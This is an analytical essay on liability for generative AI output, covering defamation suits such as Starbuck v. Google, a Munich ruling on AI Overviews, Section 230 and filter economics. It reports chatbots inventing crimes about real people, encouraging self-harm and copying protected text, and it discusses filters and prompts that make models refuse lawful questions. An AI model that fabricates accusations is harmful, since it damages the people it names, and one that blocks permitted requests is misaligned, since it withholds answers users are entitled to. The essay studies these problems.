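# How Liability for Generated Content Could Reshape Model Training, Release and Licensing

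## Who can be held liable for what a model produces

Output liability is legal responsibility for harm caused by what a generative AI model produces, whether text, images, sound or code. Separate lawsuits concern how companies obtained their training data. After chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, people soon found outputs that accused them of invented crimes, reproduced passages from copyrighted books, or encouraged users to hurt themselves. Courts in the United States and Europe have mostly applied older law to these outputs, and they have not settled who is responsible or how much fault a claimant must prove. Their decisions also matter to people outside these cases, because a company that expects to pay for harmful output has a reason to change the model, the product around it, or the terms on which others may use either.

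According to the complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), one of Google's AI tools stated on 17 October 2025 that Robby Starbuck, an American activist, had shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck says the story is entirely made up, and Google has not argued that it is true. His case raises the question of whom a person can sue over a model's false answer.

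The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the one that offers it to users in a product. Google is both here, which keeps the case simple. Suppose instead that a small firm had paid to use the model and built a background-check app on it. The firm would have shown the user the sentence and charged the subscription fee. The developer alone would have controlled the model's training, but it probably would not have known about the search. A claimant's lawyer would likely sue both and leave them to argue over who was responsible.

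A user who repeats a model's false statement to others makes the statement anew and can face a claim for it, though merely reading it is not wrongful. Liability is harder to assign when a user works to extract an unlawful answer. Jess Miers, an internet-law scholar, told the American magazine Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately got around its reasonable safeguards. Eric Goldman, a law professor, has suggested that courts may treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status for which he sees no clear precedent.

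Starbuck's claim is for defamation, which is a false statement that injures a person's reputation and that the defendant communicated to at least one other person. Lawyers call that communication *publication*. American constitutional law also requires public figures to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A notice is a complaint that tells a company about a specific harmful output. Notice matters so much in these cases because a company that has received it can no longer say that it did not know.

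Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so a record of careful testing helps the defendant. That record doesn't help under strict liability, where the defendant is liable however careful it was. Product liability covers harm from a defective product, and the defect may be in the design or in a missing warning. Textbooks usually classify it as strict liability, but American courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative existed, which brings back much of the negligence standard.

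### Four kinds of harmful output

Most disputes so far concern false statements about people, copies of protected works, illegal images, or advice and encouragement that lead to injury. Different laws govern each, and a developer's potential liability varies a lot between them.

American claimants use defamation law against false statements about people. German law reaches similar results through the general right of personality, which protects companies as well as individuals. EU data protection law gives individuals a further claim, since it requires personal data to be accurate. In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, a study of German tort law, Feng lists hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact) as possible breaches of that rule.

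Copyright law covers outputs that reproduce a protected work or resemble one too closely. It is harsher on defendants than defamation law because a company can infringe without knowing that the passage belonged to anyone. Infringement usually results from memorisation, a model's ability to closely reproduce parts of its training data. A developer may argue that the user made the copy by typing the prompt, but the Munich Regional Court rejected that argument in GEMA v. OpenAI (2025), at least for simple prompts. Outputs can also lead to trade mark claims. A perfume group has brought trade mark and competition claims before LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court, over AI-generated search answers about imitations of its scents.

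Illegal images fall first under criminal law. Most countries ban sexual images of children, and many of those bans now cover synthetic images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 also makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Covered platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

When a model's advice or encouragement leads to injury, claimants can sue for negligence and product liability without proving that anyone meant harm. Families have brought such suits over self-harm. According to Wondrasek, a federal court in Florida was willing to treat a chatbot's output as the company's own product in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025).

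One answer can fall under several of these categories of liability. A false statement that a certain mushroom is safe to eat is a matter for negligence if a reader eats the mushroom. If the same answer includes made-up poisonings at a named restaurant, the restaurant may also have a defamation claim.

### Starbuck v. Google

In 2025, six months before suing Google, Starbuck sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he later dropped the Meta suit.

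His dispute with Google began with Bard, its first public chatbot. In December 2023 he learned that Bard would give arguments for executing him if asked, and that it was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee wrote to him the same day. In February 2024, after Google had merged Bard into the newer Gemini, he complained on X again. Two days later the employee told him that she had tried to help but failed, and that she had resigned.

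Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs from Google's AI tools, dated 14 August to 17 October 2025. Some press reports describe the lawsuit as one about Bard, but these outputs are later. Nine of them concern sexual assault or other sexual misconduct, four place him at the Capitol riot, and others concern stalking, a false claim of military service and the shooting. All 22 came after two letters that Starbuck sent to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which its legal department received.

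Google moved to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication or actual malice. Judge Meghan Adams denied the motion in full on 24 July 2026. The procedural stage explains most of that result. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge takes the complaint's factual allegations as true and lets the case proceed if success is possible, a lower standard than the plausibility that federal courts require.

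Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, because the complaint did not say who had received any of the 22 statements. Starbuck relied mainly on an answer from Google's AI, which had given a figure of 2,843,917 unique users when asked how many people had received falsehoods about him. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to accept the tool's answer on this point while accusing it of fabricating nearly everything else. That objection is good and may well succeed later, since a chatbot does not ordinarily have access to a log of what other people read. Adams held only that she could not infer, before any evidence was presented, that the tool had never produced a true statement. Starbuck also alleged that two people had approached him about things they had read, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that they would eventually have to give their names and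 testify.

Google's strongest argument concerned actual malice, because a plaintiff has to show the state of mind of the particular people responsible for a publication, and no person wrote these sentences. Starbuck relied on the two letters. Adams had not seen them and did not know which falsehoods they listed, but she reasoned that they might have identified all 22 and reached the staff who police the outputs, and that those staff might have done nothing. Google answered that its lawyers are not its engineers, but Adams would not assume, without evidence, that the legal department had no part in policing outputs. She also let Starbuck rely, for now, on an output that described Google's AI as deliberately engineered to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike, although she called the theory sensational. At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing proof of actual malice,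 and a chatbot's account of its own design looks like weak evidence.

Google relied heavily on Walters v. OpenAI, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge in that case found that a reasonable reader in the recipient's position would not have taken the false output as fact, gave weight to OpenAI's disclaimers, and saw no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular output would probably be false. Adams set Walters aside mainly because it was decided after the parties had exchanged evidence, while in her case nobody had yet established what Google's disclaimers said or who saw them. She also noted a difference in substance, since Starbuck says he warned the company before the outputs appeared.

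On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applies, and that it does not presume a defamed person suffered harm. Adams found that Tennessee accepts emotional distress as harm and that Starbuck had described his distress in enough detail, so the claim survived under either state's law.

The Delaware Superior Court did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can, and Adams wrote in a footnote that she was taking no position on whether such claims are viable. The decision is therefore weak support for the claim that AI output can be defamatory, which is what people will most want to cite it for. Its practical importance is that a plaintiff whose case passes this stage can demand internal records, which here would show what Google did with the complaints.

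### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Two months earlier, a German court had considered whether a generated answer is the company's own statement, a question close to the one Google left aside in Delaware. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates with a language model and displays alongside its search results. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the bookseller Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam". Those searches returned overviews that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, bills for telephone calls that never took place, and frequent changes of name. The system had apparently mixed up the publishers behind the shop with unrelated firms.

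The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026, case 26 O 869/26) granted most of the requested preliminary injunction, an order that binds the defendant before any full trial. Each repetition can cost Google up to €250,000.

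German law separates two kinds of responsibility for an unlawful statement. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a search engine that only displays links is an *indirect* interferer, liable once somebody notifies it of a manifest violation. A *direct* interferer is liable for its own conduct. The Munich judges treated Google as a direct interferer for its AI Overviews.

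The overviews used their own wording. They affirmed the searcher's suspicion, broke the alleged scam down into typical features and ended with advice on what to do, a structure that none of the linked pages had. They also contained claims found on none of those pages. The article that both overviews cited first, a law firm's warning about another company, did not mention the publishers. The judges also saw a gap in protection if Google owed a duty only in obvious cases. The publishers could not have sued the linked websites, which had never made the accusation, so nobody would be liable for a falsehood that takes some checking to expose.

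The judges stressed fabrication most, and their reasoning is strongest on that point. An overview that accurately summarized a false newspaper article would still be in Google's words, but the injured person could sue the newspaper, so the gap in liability would largely disappear. It is much less clear whether a court would then treat Google as a direct interferer.

Google relied on a 2018 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, that search engines have no general duty to check what they link to, because the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich judges replied that links already make the internet usable and that an overview is an extra. They added that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can click through to check. The judges responded by drawing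 on press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a headline that stands on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. But the publishers lost on two statements, according to the trade news site PPC Land. One, about working with a debt collector, was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the other appeared in neither overview.

This is a limited form of liability without fault. The official German text of LG München I (2026) states that fault is irrelevant to whether somebody counts as an interferer. The remedy is an order to stop, while damages under the German Civil Code would normally still require intent or negligence.

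The judges also left open whether a duty to check might begin only with a notice, since these publishers had complained twice. That brings the ruling closer to its academic critics. Feng, writing before it, argues that a provider does not itself commit the wrong when its system generates a falsehood, and should be liable only for negligently failing to act on what it knows, usually from a notice. Upstream developers, who supply models to businesses or release them openly, would have no duty under Feng's approach to look for specific violations. A deployer that ignored two complaints would risk liability on either view, but the two differ over the first false answer, before anybody has complained.

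In a statement of 11 June, printed in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google described the decision as "not yet final". A day later, Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that the company would appeal. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Other German courts have also been moving toward liability, under different statutes. A Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a wrong overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Vetrugno also cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm ruling under unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so that case may give Germany its first authoritative answer on liability.

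### What the EU Product Liability Directive covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies from 9 December 2026, would not have helped the Munich publishers. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts some open-source software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

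According to Feng, the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover harm to reputation or intellectual property, so a person defamed by a chatbot, or a novelist whose chapters it reproduces, has to rely on national law or copyright.

Feng also argues that the directive concerns defects in the product itself and that an output is not a product. This reason seems weaker. Someone who followed a chatbot's dosage advice and ended up in hospital could argue that the system is defective because it gives such advice, without claiming that the answer itself is a product, and physical injury is clearly among the kinds of harm the directive covers. How courts will handle such a claim is unknown, but of the four kinds of harmful output, the directive is most likely to matter for advice that leads to injury.

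The EU has withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring claims for damage from AI outputs where somebody was at fault. The hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act, Europe's nearest equivalent to the American shield for platforms, protects companies that store information at a user's request. It does not protect providers of generated answers, because Feng and the Munich judges agree that they do more than store users' information.

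### Section 230 and generated text

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress enacted in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another party provided. It protected AOL from liability for defamatory posts in 1997 and helped Facebook defeat a terrorism suit in 2020 (Fortune, 2025). The statute has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, so it is no defence for copied works or the worst of the illegal images. It matters for false statements and harmful advice.

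Whether Section 230 protects generated text depends mostly on the word *another*, because the statute shields a company from liability for information provided by another party. If the chatbot's developer provided the sentence, the shield does not apply. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) takes the view that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the statute, also thinks it does not cover AI companies. The argument for protection is stronger for some products than for others. A tool that condenses a hundred customer reviews into two lines draws on what other people wrote, and a user's prompt also contributes something. That argument is hard to extend to invented details, such as a handgun and a guilty plea that appear in no source.

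Courts have not squarely decided the point for chatbots, and *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls it an issue of first impression. Nearby rulings suggest a line between sorting other people's content and adding to it. In Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. In two advertising cases, Forrest v. Meta (2024) and Bouck v. Meta (March 2026), the same court treated it as a question of fact whether Meta's tools had contributed enough to the content for Meta to lose protection. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter read Bouck as a warning that platforms may have to answer for advertisements their own AI tools produce. But Bouck is an early-stage ruling, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that it does not bind other courts.

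Some courts have withheld Section 230 protection from a platform's own design choices. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit did so in 2024 for TikTok's recommendation algorithm, and the highest court of Massachusetts has let claims over Instagram's design proceed. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* notes that many courts disagree.

Even a good Section 230 defence is now less useful to a company in the western states. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court there, held in California v. Meta that a defendant cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to pay for long lawsuits that the statute should have ended at the start. Google's motion in Delaware did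 not rely on Section 230, and Adams never mentioned it. Google may think the defence is weak for generated text, or it may just have preferred to try other arguments first. Bills now before Congress could settle the matter.

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have awarded damages for an AI system's defamatory statement. Walters ended in judgment for OpenAI, Starbuck gave up his case against Meta, and his case against Google has only survived a motion to dismiss.

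## How liability rules change a developer's choices

Liability rules can affect a developer that has never lost a lawsuit, because it chooses its filters, tuning and testing in advance, based on the liability it expects. Expected liability is roughly the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. The standard theory of how it affects behaviour comes from the economics of accident law, and much of it is the work of Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell wrote about drivers and restaurants, but his theory applies fairly well to chatbots, with one important exception.

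### Care and activity

Shavell separates the choice of how much *care* to take in an activity, such as how fast to drive, from the choice of *activity level*, such as how much to drive. For a developer, care includes testing and filters, and the activity level is the number of answers its model gives and the range of subjects it covers.

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) starts with a company that spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. A company with no liability bears only x, so it spends nothing. Under strict liability it also pays h after every accident, so its expected costs equal society's and it chooses the best level of care. Under negligence it pays h only if it took less care than the court's standard.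 If the court sets that standard at the best level, the company will meet it exactly, because taking less care would make it liable for the harm and taking more would gain it nothing.

Strict liability and negligence lead people to take the same care, but they have different effects on how much of an activity people do. A driver who meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, and so drives too much. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of taxis. Under strict liability, drivers would add the expected cost of accidents to their fares, so people would take fewer rides than under negligence, where fares leave that cost out. Under negligence, a chatbot company that took reasonable care would likewise set its subscription price without including the cost of harm from the falsehoods its chatbot still produced.

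Who gets hurt also matters. Restaurant customers who know the risk of food poisoning can allow for it when deciding whether to eat out, and users who know how often a chatbot gets dosages wrong can do the same. But a person the chatbot falsely calls a criminal may never have used it, so the market gives that person no protection.

Strict liability has another advantage where courts cannot see what a company did. Shavell (2024) argues that it encourages every kind of care, including precautions that courts cannot effectively police, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Much AI safety work is also hard for courts to police. A court can find out whether a filter existed, but it will struggle to judge how much thought went into the examples engineers used to tune the model.

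Neither rule does much to prevent harms that are too small to sue over. In one of Shavell's numerical examples, a precaution that costs 1 would cut the chance of a loss of 100 from certainty to 1%, but bringing a lawsuit costs 200. The victim won't sue because a lawsuit costs more than it could recover, so the injurer has no financial reason to take the precaution. Many false statements about private people probably also do too little harm to justify a lawsuit.

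### A worked example with invented figures

The exception is the cost of care, which the company bears entirely in Shavell's model. But when a filter wrongly blocks a lawful answer, the user who wanted it bears most of the loss.

Suppose a model causes $50,000 of expected harm per million answers. A filter costs $10,000 to run and prevents 60% of that harm, or $30,000. It also blocks some lawful answers by mistake. Each of those answers is worth $3 to society, including $0.20 to the developer. These figures are invented. The table compares a filter that makes 10,000 mistakes with one that makes 1,000.

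| Per million answers (invented figures) | 10,000 wrongful blocks | 1,000 wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost to the developer (filter and lost revenue) | $12,000 | $10,200 |
| Cost to society (filter and lost answers) | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| Result for a fully liable developer | gains $18,000 | gains $19,800 |
| Result for a developer with no liability | loses $12,000 | loses $10,200 |
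| Result for society | loses $10,000 | gains $17,000 |

A fully liable developer installs the filter in both cases, even though it leaves society worse off in the first. Without liability, the developer has no financial reason to install it in either case, although society would benefit in the second. The filter stops benefiting society at about 6,700 wrongly blocked answers, but the fully liable developer would accept almost 100,000, or a tenth of all its answers.

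A negligence rule would do better here, at least in theory. A court that counted the value of the lost answers would require only the second filter, and the developer would comply. But the court would need to know how many lawful answers each filter blocks and what they were worth, and the users who lost them are not parties to the case. If the court overlooks those users' losses, the developer installs both filters, just as it would under strict liability.

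The same mismatch weakens the case for using strict liability to limit activity. Shavell's driver gets all the enjoyment of the drive, whereas a developer might capture only $0.20 of every $3 in benefit from its answers. If it must pay for all the harm and can't charge users more, it may abandon a subject on which its answers did more good than harm.

So far the developer has been able to pay. Economists call a defendant *judgment-proof* when its assets fall short of the harm. Suppose the $50,000 in expected harm is a 1% chance of a $5 million loss, and the developer is a start-up with $1.5 million. Without the filter it expects to pay $15,000, since it cannot lose more than it has. The filter cuts the chance of the loss to 0.4% and the expected payment to $6,000. That saves the start-up $9,000, less than the $10,200 that even the more accurate filter costs, so strict liability no longer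 gives it enough reason to use one. A negligence rule still would, because a start-up that meets the standard of care avoids the whole $15,000. An insurer that could observe the start-up's care and price its policy accordingly would also help, but a company with little to lose has less reason to buy insurance.

### How liability could affect the type of system

A developer adds a filter to a system it has already chosen. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that American law also affects which system a developer chooses.

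The argument's first premise is that a model can generate a false accusation that appears nowhere in its training data, and that no known safeguard rules this out. ChatGPT 3.5, for instance, falsely reported that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, a subject he has written about. The second premise is that developers can reduce the risk in several ways, which differ in how much of the final text other people wrote and how much the company shaped. The third is that liability depends on those differences, because Section 230 protection depends on who provided the content and most claims over speech depend on what the defendant knew. If companies also respond to the liability they expect, they will favour designs that do well on those legal tests, whether or not the designs are safer.

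The argument is valid, and the article supports its technical and legal premises in detail, but the premise about companies' behaviour is weak. Henderson and colleagues assert that legal incentives will guide engineering teams for years, without giving an example of a company that chose a design for this reason.

### Four designs under Section 230

Henderson and colleagues compare four designs. The simplest is a base model, trained to predict the next words in internet text, with little further training. It rarely declines a question, so if a user asks about a person's crimes, it is likely to list some, whether or not they are real. Section 230 probably does not protect the answer, because the wording is new. A court might still apply Section 230 where the model closely copied its training data or the user's prompt.

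A system that only quotes has the best chance of immunity. Google's featured snippets, for example, answer a search with a passage from a web page. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google's automatically generated search snippets because the text came from other people. But quotation can still mislead, as when Google answered a search about what to do during a seizure with a list of things the source page had told readers *not* to do. Henderson and colleagues think a court might refuse protection in such a case, because Google's presentation reversed the meaning and caused the danger.

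A retrieval system finds relevant pages and gives them to a model, which uses them to write an answer. Section 230 should still protect the passages the model quotes, but probably not the claims it invents. Courts are left to decide about everything in between, which included much of what such systems wrote in 2023. Liu, Zhang and Liang, whom Henderson and colleagues cite, found that the cited sources fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that generative search engines wrote.

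The fourth design is a model tuned on human feedback. The company pays people to write good answers and rate the model's outputs, then trains the model to produce more of what they preferred. This generally makes the model safer, but it makes the output look more like the company's own speech, because the company commissioned the material that shaped it. Ratings from ordinary users are more likely to count as other people's content, but they are easier to abuse, as Microsoft found in 2016 when users got its chatbot Tay to produce racist posts.

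Henderson and colleagues' main warning is that a company might be immune if its model repeats horrific material word for word, but might lose that immunity if it tunes the model to avoid such material, and then have to answer for whatever gets through. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to remove a similar penalty for websites that moderated their users' posts. Henderson and colleagues propose reading Section 230(c)(2), which protects the good-faith removal of objectionable material, broadly enough that a company never faces greater liability for trying to remove false speech. They concede that courts might not extend this protection to a model whose messages the company crafted by hand.

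The penalty the paper warns of matters mainly to a company that could realistically have built its product from quotations. By the paper's own account, a base model probably has no immunity, so a developer that tunes one has little to lose.

Such a company also has to consider copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. American developers that copy protected text usually rely on *fair use*, a defence that allows some copying without permission. The defence weakens as the output relies more on particular passages. Closer quotation therefore helps a company against a defamation claim but hurts it against a copyright claim, and looser paraphrase does the opposite. Henderson and colleagues call this "somewhat of a Catch-22". A company can avoid the conflict by, for example, quoting very briefly, using works that are out of copyright, or paying for permission, but these options make the product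 less useful or more expensive.

### Later rulings and practice

The rulings on Meta's advertising tools mostly support this analysis. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reports that the investors in Bouck v. Meta said they had clicked on advertisements for a penny-stock scam in which well-known business figures appeared to promote an investment. Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool generates further text, images and video around an advertiser's message. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers, but found that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

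The legal test in the western states is whether a website "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content, according to Tushnet's blog (2026). The judge let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud proceed. In a similar case, Suddeth v. Meta, the investors complained only about tools that distributed the advertisements. Meta kept its immunity, according to Mondaq's *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense*, although the judge allowed the investors to amend their complaint. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a June 2026 post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the statute may have limited application whenever a model outputs something new. The plaintiffs "lose anyway", according to the post's headline, and a company without immunity can still win on other grounds.

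Quotation looks less safe since the Third Circuit's TikTok ruling than it did in 2023, when Henderson and colleagues could still cite a trial judge's dismissal of the case. TikTok lost protection for recommending videos that its users had made, so by the same reasoning a system that selects and arranges quotations for a particular user might lose it too.

None of these cases tested the claim about human feedback, and the evidence from practice is mixed. OpenAI was already tuning ChatGPT on contractors' answers and ratings when it launched in 2022, presumably because tuning makes a model much more useful. The leading chatbots also still write their own sentences. Some defendants do not appear to be counting on immunity. A commentator told Fortune in October 2025 that Character.AI had tried several defences in a chatbot case without raising Section 230, and Google did not rely on it against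 Starbuck. A company that does not expect an immunity defence to succeed has little reason to leave its model unsafe to preserve it.

The best evidence for the warning is legal advice that Crowell & Moring gave platforms in August 2026. The firm told those that wanted the strongest claim to immunity to avoid prompt designs, rewrites and defaults that steer outputs according to their content. A company that followed this strictly would have trouble steering its model away from accusations of crime. But the firm also recommends documenting guardrails against hallucinations, which seem to require responding to content. The advice shows that lawyers see the incentive, but it is unknown whether engineers have changed anything because of it.

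### The incentive not to know

Liability rules that depend on knowledge create a different problem, because they can discourage testing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $2,000 of testing would reveal a recurring falsehood that causes $20,000 of harm, and that correcting it would cost $1,000. A strictly liable developer runs the tests, because spending $3,000 saves it $20,000. A developer liable only for falsehoods it knows about does better by not testing, since it then spends nothing and owes nothing.

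American defamation law comes close to this second rule when the claimant is a public figure. Courts have generally required knowledge or wilful blindness about the particular statement, so a company's awareness that its model sometimes makes things up may not be enough. Henderson and colleagues warn that developers might therefore avoid investigating what their models produce and why. A jury could take a test report or a log of corrections as evidence that the company knew what its model was likely to generate, so a company that fixes errors promptly may create evidence against itself. Being notified of a false statement makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance, as Starbuck's letters to Google may yet show, but this also gives companies a reason to make complaining difficult.

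This incentive has clearly not stopped all testing. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that an early version had answered requests for ways to kill as many people as possible with one dollar and to launder money. But those tests concerned crime and violence, where developers have strong reputational reasons to look for problems. They are much weaker evidence of whether companies check what their models produce about named individuals.

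One reply to the worry is that courts already treat *wilful blindness*, the deliberate avoidance of a fact, as a form of knowledge. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit accepted in Viacom v. YouTube that it could count as knowledge of specific copyright infringements. But the Supreme Court had defined it narrowly a year earlier, in the patent case Global-Tech v. SEB. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that deleted its logs after a run of complaints might meet that definition, but one that never tested its model on the names of private citizens probably would not.

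Courts could instead decide that it is enough for a developer to know that its models produce some falsehoods. Avoiding knowledge of particular false statements would then no longer protect a developer. But every developer knows that its models produce some falsehoods, so all of them would meet the knowledge requirement for every false statement, and a rule about state of mind would become close to strict liability. Henderson and colleagues regard the question as unsettled.

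Negligence works better because it depends on what a company *should* have known. A developer is at fault if it skips a test that a reasonable developer would have run, and a record of testing can help its defence. American law generally lets private individuals sue for negligent defamation, so the incentive not to know is strongest where the claimant is a public figure or the offence requires knowledge. However, courts have been reluctant to apply negligence to published information. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to readers who were poisoned after relying on its errors. Henderson and colleagues add that a developer might spend its money on warnings instead of accuracy, and then argue that nobody could reasonably have believed the model.

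Some scholars propose that courts examine the system itself. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that an AI system's autonomy hides what its makers intended and could foresee, and propose treating its safety architecture as evidence of how much care they took. Henderson and colleagues would drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI defamation and ask whether the developer followed standard practices for reducing falsehoods, with a safe harbour for those that did. Either approach would remove most of the benefit of ignorance, since a missing safeguard would count against a developer even if no one had written a memo about it. But courts would still have to decide which safeguards were worth having, and a standard that didn't count wrongly blocked answers would repeat the mistake in the filter example.

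## Filters on prompts and answers

A company can add or tighten a filter without retraining its model, so a filter is often its quickest response to a complaint or a lawsuit. It can do this when it hosts the model, because every prompt and answer passes through servers it controls. Large providers usually run several checks on each request that address different kinds of liability.

### How a hosted product screens a request

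Suppose a small firm builds a homework app on another company's model. A student asks the app for the full lyrics of a recent hit song and whether its singer has ever been arrested. Reproducing the lyrics could infringe copyright, and inventing an arrest could defame the singer.

Before the student's message, the model receives the deployer's standing instructions, which users don't normally see. The deployer may tell the model to quote only a line or two of any song and to avoid criminal allegations about living people. Such instructions cost almost nothing, and they help a deployer show that it took reasonable care if someone sues for negligence. But models do not always follow them, and describing a professional setting can make a model more likely to refuse harmless questions. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found this effect in small models when the prompt placed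 them in criminal-law work, where people have good reason to ask about crime.

Next, a classifier scores the prompt. It is usually a smaller model trained to separate allowed text from disallowed text, and the provider decides how high a score triggers a block. This step works best when the request reveals the problem, as when somebody asks for a sexual image of a child or mentions suicide, so it mainly helps with criminal liability and negligence claims over self-harm. The student's prompt would probably pass. Unless it blocks a person's name altogether, a prompt filter is a weak defence against defamation, because the model can invent a crime in response to an innocent question.

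The model itself may then refuse the request, because its developer trained it on examples of requests it should refuse. Trained refusals matter most in product liability, where a claimant may argue that a model was defectively designed because it answered such a request. They take longer to correct than a separate filter, since changing them requires more training.

If the model does answer, the provider can check the text as the model produces it. A classifier can detect that a sentence accuses a named person of a crime, but it can't determine from the wording alone whether the accusation is true. The provider needs to compare the answer with a source, such as the web pages the answer cites, as the Munich judges suggested for AI Overviews.

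Copying is easier to detect, because the provider can compare the answer with the protected work. A simple matching filter divides protected texts into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and stores them in an index. It then looks up each eight-word run in the answer, which it stops or shortens if enough consecutive runs match one work. The hard part is deciding how long a match to allow. A limit of 50 words would stop a page of a novel but might let through a whole chorus, while a limit of ten would catch the chorus but also block critics' quotations and stock phrases that nobody owns. Some suppliers promise to cover a customer's copyright losses only if the customer keeps such a filter on. The filter does not remove text that the model has memorised, and in GEMA v. OpenAI the Munich court treated memorised text as a copy in its own right.

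Finally, the provider logs the exchange, and staff or another model may review it. Logs help a company find a recurring falsehood after receiving notice of it and obey an injunction against repeating it, but they also reduce users' privacy. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began keeping all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, for safety purposes only. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some outside testers withheld confidential prompts from Claude Fable 5 because of this policy. Others could not fully evaluate the model because its filters blocked their questions or sent them to a weaker model.

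### The arithmetic of errors

Harmful outputs are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are lawful. Suppose 100 in every million prompts would lead to output that somebody could successfully sue over. One filter catches 95% of those prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. A stricter one catches 99% and wrongly flags 2%.

| Per million prompts (invented figures) | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
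|---|---|---|
| Actionable outputs stopped | 95 | 99 |
| Actionable outputs missed | 5 | 1 |
| Lawful requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The stricter filter stops four more actionable outputs and blocks about 15,000 more lawful requests, or 3,750 for each extra success.

A company that pays for the harmful answers its filter misses, but not for the lawful ones it blocks, will tend to choose the stricter filter anyway. In the earlier filter example, each lawful answer is worth $3 to society and $0.20 to the company, so the stricter filter's extra blocks cost society $45,000 and the company $3,000. The company gains from the stricter filter if each miss costs it more than $750, but society gains only if each miss does more than $11,250 of harm. If the harm per miss is between those amounts and the company pays for all of it,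 the company will choose a filter that leaves society worse off.

American copyright law can easily push a company past that point. A claimant can usually choose fixed damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving any loss. But most infringements never lead to a lawsuit, and a song counts as one work no matter how often a model repeats it, so the expected cost of one more copy may be far below $750. The $0.20 may also be too low, because a customer who keeps getting refusals may cancel their subscription. The more of its users' loss a company bears this way, the closer its choice comes to the best one for society.

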